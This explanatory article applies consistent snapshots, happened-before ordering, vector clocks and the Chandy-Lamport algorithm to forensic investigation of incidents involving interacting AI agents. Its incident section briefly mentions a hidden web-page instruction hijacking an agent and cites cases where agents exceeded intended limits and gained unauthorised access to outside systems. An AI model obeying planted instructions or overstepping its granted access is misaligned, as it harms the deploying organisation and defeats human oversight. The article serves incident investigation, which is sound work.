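# Consistent snapshots of interacting AI agents for incident investigation

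## AI agents, incidents and forensic copies

A consistent snapshot is a set of records from several programs that exchange messages, in which every recorded effect appears with its cause. For example, if one program's record includes the arrival of a message, the sender's record includes the sending of it. Computer scientists learned how to take such snapshots of ordinary programs in the 1980s. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks with little supervision. Companies now run these agents in groups, and when a group causes harm, someone has to reconstruct the messages its agents exchanged.

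### The parts of a deployment

An agent is a language model together with its scaffold, the ordinary software that feeds the model text, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. The model only receives and produces text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the scaffold as code that structures the model's inputs and outputs and mediates its interactions with users and tools. The scaffold combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any recent results into one input, sends it to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, such as a browser, a command line or a bank account, the scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the next input. This loop repeats until the task ends.

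Between rounds, the scaffold stores whatever the agent will need again. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) forensically examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. OpenClaw keeps the agent's memory in plain text files and a small database for searching them by meaning. It also writes transcripts, which are stored sequences of an agent's inputs, reasoning text, outputs and tool calls. Gruber and Hilgert rank transcripts above every other trace the program leaves.

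*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) represents a multi-agent system as a finite set of agents that share a memory and a list of tools. In each operation, the agent reads, the model generates, and then the agent writes. The shared memory can change during generation, so an agent may act on information that another agent has already replaced. Real products implement this scheme in different ways. Agents in Microsoft's AutoGen pass messages to each other, LangGraph moves a shared state through a graph of steps, and CrewAI relies on delegation.

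Agents can also belong to different organisations. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) studies the Agent2Agent protocol, under which an agent looks up a remote agent's published card, sends a request to the address on it, receives a task in return and later collects the finished product. The model is often hosted by another company too, and the scaffold reaches it over a network. Evidence of a realistic incident is therefore spread across several parties. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) lists four places to look: the model provider, the framework that coordinates the agents, the tool provider and the organisation that deployed the system.

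### Incidents and the questions they raise

The usual definition of an AI incident, which Ezell and colleagues quote from the OECD, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is a hazard. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose, on behalf of the US standards institute NIST, dividing the field into attacks on an AI system and harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. An incident involving several agents can fall under both headings. For example, a hidden instruction on a web page may hijack one agent, which then misdirects others that are working as designed.

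The categories can also include agents that overstep without any attacker. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) cite recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, including the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

After an ordinary break-in, an investigator asks what happened on the machine. For agents, Gruber and Hilgert argue, the central question is what the agent did as against what its user requested, knew or intended. Where several agents took part, the answer depends on three further questions:

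- Who told whom what?
- What did each agent know when it acted? In practice this means the text that the scaffold had placed in the model's input by that moment.
- What was still pending? Some messages may have left one agent without reaching another, and some tool calls may have been waiting for approval.

OpenClaw can hold a risky tool call until a person approves it, and it queues messages for a busy session. An investigator who copies the agent's files without this pending work may conclude that the agent was idle when it was about to act.

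Sardianos and colleagues separate the reconstruction of events from two later judgments, what caused the harm and who is accountable for it, and say that each needs its own standard of evidence. Snapshots help with the reconstruction, and because both judgments depend on it, an error in the sequence of events also affects the finding of blame.

Guidance exists on what to collect. Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, add the agent's memory, its connections to other agents, the messages exchanged and the intermediate states of any sub-agents. They also identify delays, unsynchronized clocks and data that differ between instances as technical challenges in reporting incidents, but do not solve them. An investigator can therefore collect everything on these lists and still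 have copies taken at different moments.

### How investigators copy evidence

Forensic acquisition means copying data from a system so that the copy can serve as evidence. A hard disk that nobody is using is simple to acquire. The analyst copies it bit by bit onto a disk the analyst controls and then works only on the copy. Volatile data, which are held chiefly in main memory and disappear when the machine loses power, are harder to acquire. For *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), researchers ran language models on their own computers. They imaged the disks before and after installing the software, and captured live memory during chats because a user's prompt may never be written to disk. A live capture takes time, and the machine keeps changing during the capture.

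Two safeguards protect a copy after it is made. The first is a cryptographic hash, a short value that a fixed procedure computes from the data. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit value from a file of any size, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different value. An analyst who publishes or signs the hash on the day of copying can later show that the file is unchanged, provided that nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. The second safeguard is the chain of custody, a written record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it.

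Speed matters as well, because the people responding to an incident destroy traces of it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) advises making forensic copies before containment. Its containment measures for models with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which would erase evidence. It also advises keeping the raw outputs, since a model given the same input will not in general produce the same output again, so an investigator cannot count on rerunning the agent to recover a lost reply.

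Alshammari and colleagues have applied hashing to exchanges between agents. Their prototype turns each observation into a record, derives links between records, such as the one between a request and the address it went to, and hashes every record and link. It then combines the hashes in pairs, level by level, until one value remains, and signs that value. If anyone later inserts, deletes or alters a record or link, the recomputed value no longer matches the signed one. In 240 test runs, the prototype reported the expected irregularity in all 120 runs where one had been planted and raised no alarm in the other 120. The method can't detect changes made before signing or messages the software never captured.

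Sardianos and colleagues also argue that tamper-evident logs prove that existing entries are unaltered, but not that the log is complete. Their design numbers the entries in each channel, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. This improves on hashing alone, but it covers only the channels being monitored.

### Two sound copies and a false story

Suppose a company runs a planning agent, which decides what to order, and a buying agent, which can pay. An investigator's tool copies the planner's record at 14:02. At 14:03 the planner sends the buyer an instruction to pay a supplier 18,000 euros. The buyer pays at 14:04, and the tool copies the buyer's record at 14:05.

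The planner sent the buyer an instruction, but only the buyer's record contains it, because the copy of the planner's record ends a minute before the instruction was sent. Both copies are exact, their hashes match, and the chain of custody is unbroken. Even so, an investigator comparing them could wrongly conclude that the buyer's model made up the instruction or that an outsider forged it, and that the planner had no part in the payment. Together, the two copies describe a state that the system was never in. In distributed computing terms, they do not form a consistent cut, which is a choice of stopping points that includes the cause of every event it includes.

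An alert investigator would compare the times of copying and become suspicious, but in a real deployment those times are uncertain. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends treating a timestamp *t* as a range from *t* − ε to *t* + ε, where ε is the possible error of the clock, and using timestamps to order two events only if their ranges do not overlap. With an error of two minutes, the planner's 14:03 could be any time from 14:01 to 14:05, and the buyer's 14:04 any time from 14:02 to 14:06. These ranges overlap, so the investigator cannot tell from the timestamps which event came first. If the buyer's clock runs slow, its log may even date the payment before the instruction. The investigator can instead work out the order from the message, because it cannot have arrived before it was sent.

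The investigator can sometimes copy the planner again later, if its records survive. OpenClaw writes part of its runtime log to a directory for temporary files. The EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, under rules that will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may pass before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker planted in small steps. The second copy will also contain everything the planner has done since the payment, which the investigator must separate from what it had done by then.

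### Where the idea came from

The consistent snapshot came to forensics from distributed computing, the study of programs that run on separate machines and cooperate by sending messages. Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) deals with programs that share neither a clock nor a memory, so they cannot all record themselves at the same instant. The recording must also not alter the work in progress. The paper compares the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, too wide for one picture. The photographers have to take several pictures at slightly different times, without asking the birds to hold still, and piece together something meaningful. Lamport recalls that Chandy put the problem to him over dinner, and that by the next morning each of them had found the same solution.

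They had two uses in mind. One was detecting conditions that persist once they arise, such as a computation that has finished or a set of programs that are all waiting for one another. The other was checkpointing, which means saving a state from which work can restart after a failure. They did not discuss investigating crimes or accidents.

Researchers in forensic computing drew on this work to set a standard for copies of running machines. Vömel and Freiling (2012), in *Correctness, Atomicity, and Integrity*, proposed the three criteria in their title for copies of main memory. Atomicity requires that a copy respect cause and effect. Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling (2022), in *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing*, make the link to the earlier work explicit by stating that a copy is atomic in the 2012 sense if the events behind it form a consistent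 cut.

Forensics adopted the consistency criterion but not the snapshot algorithm. Ottmann and colleagues advise against complex snapshot algorithms in forensics because an investigator should disturb the observed system as little as possible. Their advice concerns phones, PCs and servers, where one central clock can order events. Agents spread over several companies' machines have no such clock, so the advice carries less weight for them.

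### Whether anyone has built one

As of December 2026, no published system appears to take a consistent snapshot across deployed language-model agents for forensic use. The closest system is Flink Agents, which is based on Flink, open-source software that processes streams of events on many machines. Flink periodically saves checkpoints using a method derived from Chandy and Lamport's, and tutorials such as *Flink Series, Part 4* discuss the two together. The Apache Flink project (2026) announced that Flink Agents extends this checkpointing to agent actions, model inference and tool calls. The version Xie (2026) presented in June in *Apache Flink Agents 0.3.0 Release Announcement* is still a preview. It covers agents that run inside Flink, and its checkpoints are meant for resuming work after a crash.

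Most other work on saving agents' state has the same aim. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a checkpoint that covers a family of agent processes, their messages and their pending actions, but not the state held by the model's provider. *Reliability-aware AI Agent Execution in Collaborative Edge Computing* (2026) uses the term "consistent cut" for a saved bundle of context, workflow status, tool results and files. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) surveys twelve checkpoint systems. Among them, LangGraph and CrewAI save the framework's own state so that an operator can restart from a chosen step.

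Engineers and investigators need different things from a checkpoint. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a consistent snapshot may contain a document that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions. An engineer who wants to resume work has reason to skip that snapshot and restart from one without these problems, but for an investigator the failed document may be the most important evidence.

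Other tools have similar names or methods. The "Snapshot Mode" of *Repair or Resample?* (2026) records the model and tool interactions of an entire run for later replay, which helps with debugging but does not identify a common moment across agents. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) tracks which events could have influenced others to check rules while the agents run.

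Sardianos and colleagues call their forensic design "an architecture, not a system", and it contains no snapshot algorithm. Alshammari and colleagues have a working prototype, but it runs on selected records of exchanges rather than the agents' full state. Gruber and Hilgert took a series of disk images from a single virtual machine. An informal wiki note, *Chandy–Lamport algorithm*, proposes using consistent cuts in incident reports but offers no implementation.

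## Causal order and consistent cuts

The copied records of the planner and the buyer stopped at inconsistent points. Distributed computing has an exact test for whether stopping points are consistent, and the test does not require clocks. An example with money is the easiest to follow, because credits that vanish or appear from nowhere are easy to notice.

Agent A holds 100 spending credits, agent B holds 50 and agent C holds none, which makes 150 in total. Four events then take place in this order:

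1. A sends B 30 credits with an instruction to buy a dataset (message m1). A now holds 70.
2. B, which m1 has not yet reached, sends A 10 credits (message m2). B now holds 40.
3. A receives m2 and holds 80.
4. B receives m1 and holds 70.

C does nothing for now. The investigator has A's and B's records but did not watch the events happen.

### What synchronized clocks leave open

Computers' clocks drift apart because the crystals inside the machines run at slightly different rates (Kessler, *Time and State in Distributed Systems*). Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, puts the error of a typical crystal clock at about one part in a million. Two such clocks can drift apart by up to 0.17 seconds in a day, while a message between machines in the same building may take less than a thousandth of a second. Software can reduce the error by exchanging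 messages but can't eliminate it, and Lamport derives a bound on what remains. For clocks that are only approximately synchronized, *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* defines two orderings, in which one event "definitely occurred before" another or only "possibly occurred before" it.

Even if a perfect global clock let every process save its state at once, messages could still be in transit, as Blanton (2026) points out in *Global States*, a university lecture. Suppose A and B record their balances at the same instant, just after A sends m1. The records show 70 and 50 credits, a total of 120. They omit the other 30, which are in m1 and have not reached B.

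Babaoğlu and Marzullo (1993), in *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems*, show that a clock-based method must also record messages in transit. Every process records its own state at an agreed time, then records the messages from each neighbour until one arrives from that neighbour with a timestamp at or after the agreed time. The messages recorded before that one were in transit at the agreed time. The method works, but it assumes perfect clocks and a known limit on message delay.

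Exact times can also mislead an investigator about whether one event influenced another. B sent the 10 credits before A's instruction arrived, so the credits were not a response to it. But A had sent the instruction before B sent the credits, so an investigator with perfect timestamps might think they were. Schwarz and Mattern point out in *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations* that the times of two events generally cannot prove that the events are unrelated.

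### Happened-before

Lamport's solution was to define the order of events without physical clocks. He treats each process as a sequence of events, and counts sending a message and receiving one as events. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, only if this follows from three rules:

1. If *a* and *b* are events in the same process and *a* comes first, then *a* → *b*.
2. If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is the receipt of that message, then *a* → *b*.
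3. If *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, then *a* → *c*.

A's sending of m1 happened before A's receipt of m2 (rule 1) and before B's receipt of m1 (rule 2). Now suppose B pays 20 credits to C after receiving m1. A's sending of m1 then happened before C's receipt of the credits (rule 3), even though A never contacted C.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Despite the name, concurrent events may be hours apart. In the example, the sending of m1 and m2 are concurrent events, and so are the two receipts. Happened-before is a partial order because some pairs of events have no order, and Lamport warns that problems often arise when people overlook this.

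Lamport compares the definition to special relativity, where the order of two events depends on whether a signal could have passed between them. But his relation counts only messages that processes actually sent, so an investigator can apply the rules to a record of what happened without working out what else might have happened.

### Possible influence and actual cause

Lamport also gives the relation a causal reading, in which *a* → *b* means only that *a* could have affected *b*. Babaoğlu and Marzullo note that cause and effect are certain only between the sending and the receipt of the same message. In all other cases, the earlier event may or may not have influenced the later one. For example, A's sending of m1 happened before A's receipt of m2 but did not influence it, because B sent m2 without having seen m1.

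This matters most when the later event did harm. Suppose that B's payment to C was fraudulent. A's instruction happened before the payment, so it could have prompted the payment. But B had also received its system prompt, its user's request and every earlier message by then. Any of these could have prompted the payment too, and the investigator needs evidence beyond the order of events to choose between them. Schwarz and Mattern expected actual causation to be much harder to track than potential causation, which is one reason most work in the field deals only with potential causation.

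Happened-before is more useful for ruling out causes. If *a* did not happen before *b*, then *a* did not cause *b*, provided the records cover every path by which *a* could have influenced *b*. A's instruction therefore cannot have caused B to send the 10 credits, even though A's and B's clocks both put the instruction first. In *Logical Time*, Mattern compares this use of time to checking whether an alibi event and a criminal act could be causally connected.

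The requirement for complete records is hard to meet. In Lamport's example, a person submits a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who submits a second request on a different computer. The system may order the second request before the first because neither computer has a record of the call. Babaoğlu and Marzullo retell a more dangerous case. One process detects that a steam pipe has burst, and another, a few metres downstream, detects a drop in pressure. Both report to a controller. The pressure report arrives first, so the controller applies more heat before receiving the report of the burst. An investigator who saw only the messages would conclude that the heat burst the pipe. In fact, the burst had already caused the pressure drop through the pipe itself, which no message log covers. Babaoğlu and Marzullo conclude that systems with such hidden channels need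 an order based on real time. Clocks are therefore still useful evidence when an investigator suspects that agents influenced each other outside the recorded channels.

### The nine cuts of A and B

A cut is a choice of one stopping point in each agent's history. It includes every event up to that point and none after it. A cut C is consistent if it meets this condition for all events *e* and *f*:

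if *e* is in C and *f* → *e*, then *f* is in C.

A message is in transit if the cut includes its sending but not its receipt, and an orphan if the cut includes its receipt but not its sending. A consistent cut may contain any number of in-transit messages but no orphans.

To tell whether a cut is consistent, an investigator only has to check for orphans. A cut takes each agent's history from the beginning without gaps, so it can't break rule 1 by leaving out an agent's earlier event. Rule 3 only chains together steps of the other two kinds. Any violation must therefore involve rule 2, which means the cut includes a message's receipt but not its sending. On a diagram where each agent is a horizontal line, time runs to the right and each message is an arrow, the cut is a line across the agents' lines. The cut is consistent if no arrow crosses it from right to left.

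A and B each have two events, so each has three possible stopping points, and together they have nine possible cuts. C has no events and holds nothing, so it doesn't affect the cuts.

| A's record stops | B's record stops | A holds | B holds | In transit | Total | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | at the start | 100 | 50 | 0 | 150 | yes |
| after sending m1 | at the start | 70 | 50 | 30 | 150 | yes |
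| after receiving m2 | at the start | 80 | 50 | 30 | 160 | no, m2 is an orphan |
| at the start | after sending m2 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 150 | yes |
| after sending m1 | after sending m2 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 150 | yes |
| after receiving m2 | after sending m2 | 80 | 40 | 30 | 150 | yes |
| at the start | after receiving m1 | 100 | 70 | 10 | 180 | no, m1 is an orphan |
| after sending m1 | after receiving m1 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 150 | yes |
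| after receiving m2 | after receiving m1 | 80 | 70 | 0 | 150 | yes |

Seven of the nine cuts are consistent. One of these stops A after it has sent m1 and B at its start. The balances add up to 120 credits and another 30 are in transit, which gives the correct total of 150. An inconsistent cut stops A at its start and B at its end. The balances then add up to 170 credits with 10 more in transit, which is 30 too many. Those 30 are counted in A's balance because A has not yet sent them, and again in B's because B has already received them. This makes m1 an orphan, like the planner's instruction to pay the supplier.

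An investigator who records only balances would miss the credits in transit and might report a theft. Babaoğlu and Marzullo point out that the investigator can work out what was in transit if each agent's record lists the messages it has sent and received. The messages in transit from A to B are those that A lists as sent but B does not list as received.

Totals expose an orphan here only because both messages carry money. If m1 had contained only the instruction, the totals for the cut with A at its start and B at its end would have been correct, but the cut would still have been inconsistent. Most messages between agents move no money, and the errors they produce can be harder to see. Babaoğlu and Marzullo describe a monitor that asks three servers which requests they have yet to answer. According to the replies, server 1 is waiting for server 3, server 3 for server 2 and server 2 for server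 1, so the monitor reports that all three are stuck, although they never were. Server 3 replied late, and its reply included a request that server 1 sent only after giving its own reply. Babaoğlu and Marzullo call this a ghost deadlock.

### Testing a cut with vector clocks

An investigator can look for orphans by eye when there are two agents and four events, but with more, it helps to attach a vector clock to every event. A vector clock is a list of counters, one for each agent. Several researchers invented it independently in the 1980s. All counters start at zero, and each agent adds one to its own counter at each of its events. It attaches a copy of its list to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it also compares the attached list with its own and keeps the larger number for each entry.

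With the counters in the order A, B, C, the four events have these vectors:

- A sends m1: (1, 0, 0)
- B sends m2: (0, 1, 0)
- A receives m2: (2, 1, 0)
- B receives m1: (1, 2, 0)

In an event's vector, the agent's own counter counts its events so far, and each other counter counts the events of another agent that happened before this event. The last vector in the list belongs to B's second event, and one of A's events happened before it.

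One event happened before another if and only if no counter in its vector is larger than the matching counter in the other's and at least one is smaller. The vectors for the two sendings, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), fail this comparison in both directions, so the sendings are concurrent. Lamport's own logical clock, which is a single counter, always gives a cause a lower number than its effect, but an event with a lower number did not necessarily influence one with a higher number.

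To test a cut, take the vector of the last event it includes for each agent, or all zeros for an agent still at its start. Write V(*i*) for agent *i*'s vector and V(*i*)[*j*] for agent *j*'s counter in it. The cut is consistent if and only if, for every pair of agents *i* and *j*,

V(*i*)[*i*] ≥ V(*j*)[*i*].

In a consistent cut, no agent's record depends on more of A's events than A's own record includes, and the same holds for B and C. If we stop A at its start and B at its end, their vectors are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0). B's record depends on one event of A's, but A's record includes none, so the cut is inconsistent. If we instead stop A after it sends m1, its vector is (1, 0, 0). A's counter is then 1 in both vectors, and B's is 2 in its own vector and 0 in A's, so the cut is consistent.

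The test needs only one vector per agent, however long the histories are. But while the system runs, every message must carry a vector with one entry per agent, and someone has to build this into the scaffolds before an incident. If nobody did, an investigator may still be able to compute the vectors afterwards from logs that match each message's receipt to its sending.

### Consistent cuts that never happened

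If an investigator could freeze all the agents at the same instant, their states would form a consistent cut, because no message arrives before its sender sends it. But a consistent cut need not be a state the system passed through. In the actual order of events, the balances of A and B were 100 and 50, then 70 and 50, then 70 and 40, then 80 and 40, and finally 80 and 70. These are five of the seven consistent cuts. The system never passed through the other two, where the balances are 100 and 40 or 70 and 70.

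The state with 70 credits each combines A's balance between sending m1 and receiving m2 with B's balance after receiving m1. A and B would have held 70 at the same time if m1 had reached B before m2 reached A. In fact m2 arrived first, but no message connects the two receipts, so the message records fit either order. Schwarz and Mattern illustrate this by stretching and compressing each process's timeline. If the events on each timeline stay in order and no message arrives before it was sent, the new diagram fits the records as well as the original. Every consistent cut appears as a single instant in some such diagram.

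The records are consistent with four orders of events. Both sends come before both receipts, but the two sends could have happened in either order, and so could the two receipts. Two of these orders pass through the state with 70 credits each.

*Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (Cooper and Marzullo, 1991) proposed two ways to describe what such records establish about a condition. The condition *possibly* held if it was true at some point in at least one order of events that fits the records. It *definitely* held if it was true at some point in every such order. The condition "A and B held 70 credits each" possibly held, but it did not definitely hold, because it is never true in two of the four orders.

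An investigator can sometimes show that a state must have occurred. Cooper and Marzullo group the consistent cuts by how many events they include. Each possible order of events adds one event at a time, so it passes through exactly one consistent cut of each size. In the credits example, only one of the three cuts with two events is consistent. In that cut, A has 70 credits, B has 40, and both messages are in transit. Every possible order passes through it, so the investigator can establish without timestamps that both payments were definitely under way at the same moment.

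Checking every cut soon becomes impractical. Ten agents with 100 events each have up to 101¹⁰ cuts, or about 10²⁰. Schwarz and Mattern describe a faster way to check *possibly* when the condition is made up of separate conditions on single agents, such as "A holds 70 and B holds 70". The method moves forward through one agent's events at a time, and its work grows only in proportion to the total number of events.

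### What a witness can testify to

If an expert finds a consistent cut in which the agents hold 70 credits each, and testifies that they held those balances at the same time, the testimony is false even though the records are accurate. The expert can truthfully say that the records do not rule it out. From the same records, the expert can also state as fact that both payments were in transit together at some point, and that A never held 100 credits while B held 70.

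A result of "possibly" does not mean that a condition was unlikely, either. The balances of 70 and 50 did occur, just after A sent m1, but the records show only that they possibly did, because B might have sent m2 first. Cooper and Marzullo add that *definitely* covers only what one can detect from the messages between processes, so a condition that fails the test may still have held.

Two competent experts can therefore disagree about whether the state with 70 credits each occurred, if each reconstructs a single order of events and treats it as the history. Schwarz and Mattern consider two observers of one computation in this situation and conclude that neither observation is the correct one. Investigators should state whether a finding holds in one order that fits the records or in all such orders.

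Cooper and Marzullo had debugging in mind, where it is often enough to know that a state was possible. They argue that if an erroneous state was possible, the program almost certainly has a bug, even if this run never entered that state. Schwarz and Mattern give the example of traffic lights that should never be green at the same time. An engineer who learns that two lights were possibly green together has found a fault to repair, but a court deciding who caused a particular collision needs to know whether both were green at the time.

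Schwarz and Mattern prove that *possibly* and *definitely* give the same answer for a condition that stays true once it has become true, such as "B has received the instruction". They also give the same answer for a condition on one agent alone, such as "A held 80 credits at some point", because every order that fits the records keeps that agent's own events in sequence. An investigator can often put a question in one of these forms. For example, whether B had received the instruction when it paid C depends on B's record alone.

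When the question does concern two agents at one moment, clocks can help narrow the answer. If the timestamps of the two receipts are far enough apart, given the clocks' error, to show that A received m2 before B received m1, they rule out the two orders in which both agents held 70 credits at once. Otherwise, that state remains possible.

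## The Chandy–Lamport snapshot algorithm

An investigator can use vector clocks to check whether existing records form a consistent cut. Collecting such records from running agents is harder, because each agent has to end its record without knowing where the others end theirs. Chandy and Lamport solved this by sending one extra message on each channel. Their algorithm needs no clocks, and the processes keep working while it runs.

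### What each process can record

Chandy and Lamport model a system as a finite set of processes and one-way channels. Agents A, B and C can all send messages to each other, so they have six channels, one in each direction between each pair. Channels lose no messages and deliver them in the order they were sent, but a message may take any finite time to arrive. A process can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives, so it cannot observe messages in transit.

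The 1985 paper illustrates the difficulty with a single token that two processes, p and q, pass back and forth. Suppose p records its state while it holds the token, then sends the token to q. If the channel's state is recorded at this point, the snapshot contains two tokens, one in p and one in the channel. If the channel's state is instead recorded first, while the channel is empty, and p records its state after sending the token, the snapshot contains no token. To avoid both errors, the channel's recorded state must contain exactly the messages that p sent before recording its state and that q had not received before recording its own.

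Suppose the sender has sent *n* messages along a channel when it records its state, and the receiver has received *m* of them when it records its own. The channel has no orphans if *n* ≥ *m*, and messages *m* + 1 to *n* are then in transit. The receiver can count *m* and sees each later message as it arrives, but it doesn't know *n*. The sender can indicate *n* by sending a special message, the marker, directly after message *n*.

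### The marker rules

Any process can start a snapshot at any time by recording its own state. From then on, every process follows two rules:

- **Sending:** After recording its state, a process sends one marker along each outgoing channel before it sends anything else along that channel.
- **Receiving:** If a marker arrives at a process that has not yet recorded its state, the process records its state before receiving anything more from that channel, and records the channel as empty. If the process has already recorded its state, it records the channel as the list of messages that arrived between that moment and the marker.

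When a process receives its first marker, it records its state and then sends markers of its own, so the markers spread through the system. It records the channel that the first marker arrived on as empty, because every message sent on that channel before the marker has already arrived and is reflected in the process's recorded state. The markers are not part of the snapshot.

A process has finished once a marker has arrived on each of its incoming channels. Since each process records its state only once, each channel carries exactly one marker, and every process can detect locally when it has finished. The algorithm ends when all processes have finished. For it to end in finite time, no marker may remain in a channel forever, and every process must either start the snapshot on its own or be reachable through a path of channels from a process that did. Several processes can start the snapshot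 at once without coordinating.

When the algorithm finishes, each process holds one piece of the snapshot, and a separate step has to collect the pieces. Chandy and Lamport suggest that each process send its piece along all its outgoing channels and forward each piece the first time it receives it. Edsger Dijkstra, who worked through the algorithm before its publication, proposed sending the pieces to a central point instead. This suits an investigation better because the agents then never receive copies of each other's records.

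These rules would have prevented the false story about the planner and the buyer. If the planner had recorded its state at 14:02, it would have sent a marker to the buyer before sending the 14:03 instruction. The buyer would have received the marker first and recorded its state before reading the instruction. Neither record would contain the instruction or the payment, and the investigator would need another snapshot, started after 14:04, to see them.

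### A run with credits

Suppose A starts a snapshot just after sending B the 30 credits.

1. A sends m1 and holds 70. It records 70 and sends markers to B and C. The marker to B travels behind m1.
2. B, which has received nothing yet, sends m2 and holds 40.
3. A receives m2 and holds 80. A has already recorded its state and has no marker from B yet, so it logs m2 as in transit.
4. B receives m1 and holds 70.
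5. B receives A's marker, the first to reach it. It records 70, records the channel from A as empty and sends markers to A and C.
6. C receives A's marker, also its first. It records 0, records the channel from A as empty and sends markers to A and B.
7. The remaining four markers arrive. A records the channel from B as containing m2. The other three channels are empty.

Six markers have now crossed the six channels, and the snapshot is complete:

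| Agent | Recorded balance | Recorded as in transit to it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 from B, nothing from C |
| B | 70 | nothing from A or C |
| C | 0 | nothing from A or B |

The total is 70 + 70 + 0 + 10 = 150 credits, as it should be. A's entry may look odd because A recorded a balance of 70 but also logged the arrival of another 10. A teaching post, *an example run of the chandy lamport snapshot algorithm* (2019), describes a student's question about a similar case. The answer is that the logged message belongs to the channel's state, and its receipt is not part of the receiver's state.

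*Safe to Resume?*, the survey of systems that save AI agents' state, uses a checkpoint model that draws on Chandy and Lamport's work but omits messages in transit. In this example, such a checkpoint would contain only 140 credits.

A already held 80 credits when B reached 70, so the system was never in the recorded state. That state is one of the two consistent cuts that the system did not pass through.

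### Why no message is an orphan

Suppose the snapshot contained an orphan message *m*, which process P sent after recording its state and process Q received before recording its own.

1. P recorded its state before sending *m*, so it also sent a marker along the channel before *m*.
2. The channel delivers messages in order, so the marker reached Q before *m* did.
3. Q must record its state, if it has not already done so, when the marker arrives and before it receives anything more from that channel.
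4. Q therefore recorded its state before receiving *m*, which contradicts the assumption.

The snapshot also counts every earlier message exactly once. A message that P sent before recording its state reaches Q before the marker does. If Q has not yet recorded its own state, the message becomes part of that state; otherwise, Q logs it in the channel. *Global State and Snapshot Recording Algorithms* (Kshemkalyani and Singhal, 2008) defines a consistent global state by these two requirements: messages sent before the sender records its state appear once, and later ones do not appear. The total in the example is therefore 150 no matter which agent starts the snapshot or when.

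The proof depends on step 2. If *m* could overtake the marker, Q might receive *m* before recording its state, so channels that do not preserve order need a different version of the algorithm.

Dijkstra (1983), in *The Distributed Snapshot of K. M. Chandy and L. Lamport*, explains the proof with colours. Each machine starts white and turns red when it records its state, and each message has the colour its sender had when sending it. The snapshot is consistent exactly when no white machine accepts a red message. If this condition holds, one could adjust the machines' speeds so that they all turn red at the same moment without changing what any of them does. If a white machine accepts a red message, no such adjustment is possible, because the sender must have turned red before the receiver.

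*A Formal Proof of The Chandy--Lamport Distributed Snapshot Algorithm* (Fiedler and Traytel, 2020) gives a computer-checked proof that the algorithm terminates and that its result is correct.

### The reachability theorem

Chandy and Lamport give their own example of a recorded state that never occurred, and ask what use the algorithm is in that case. They answer with a theorem about three states. Let *S*(start) be the state of the whole system when the algorithm begins, *S*(end) its state when the algorithm finishes, and *S*\* the state in the snapshot. Then:

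- *S*\* is reachable from *S*(start).
- *S*(end) is reachable from *S*\*.

State B is reachable from state A if the system could perform some sequence of events that leads from A to B. The sequence in the theorem also contains the same events that actually took place, and only those that occurred while the snapshot was running may be in a different order.

To prove this, we call an event early if it happened before its process recorded its state, and late if it happened after. In the actual order, a late event in one process may come before an early event in another. When a late event comes directly before an early one, the two must belong to different processes, because within one process all early events come first. The early event also can't be the receipt of a message sent in the late event, because that message would be an orphan. Neither event depends on the other, so they can trade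 places without changing the state the system reaches after both.

Each swap leaves one fewer pair of events in which a late event comes before an early one. After a finite number of swaps, all early events come before all late ones. At the boundary between them, every process is in the state it recorded and every channel contains exactly the messages recorded for it, so the global state there is *S*\*.

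In the credits example, one swap is enough. The actual order was:

1. A sends m1 (early).
2. B sends m2 (early).
3. A receives m2 (late).
4. B receives m1 (early).

If the last two events are swapped, B's receipt of m1 becomes the third event. A and B then hold 70 credits each and m2 is in transit, as in the snapshot. The algorithm began just after the first event, when A held 70 credits, B held 50 and 30 were in transit. From there, the system could have reached the recorded state if B had sent m2 and then received m1. A's receipt of m2 would then bring the system to the real final balances of 80 for A and 70 for B.

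In Cooper and Marzullo's terms, the system *possibly* passed through the recorded state. The theorem also says that this state must fall between the start and the end of the snapshot, so an investigator should note both times. If no agent sent, received or did anything else in between, the recorded state is the actual one. If the snapshot took a long time and the agents were busy, the recorded state may combine local states that were far apart in time.

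### Properties that stay true

The theorem is most useful for stable properties, which, once true, remain true in every state that the system can reach from then on. Besides finished computations and deadlocks, Chandy and Lamport give the example of a system that has lost all the tokens it passes around. To test for a stable property, one takes a snapshot and checks whether the property is true in *S*\*:

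- If it is true in *S*\*, it is also true at the end of the snapshot, because *S*(end) is reachable from *S*\*.
- If it is false in *S*\*, it was also false at the start. Had it been true then, it would have remained true in *S*\*, which is reachable from *S*(start).

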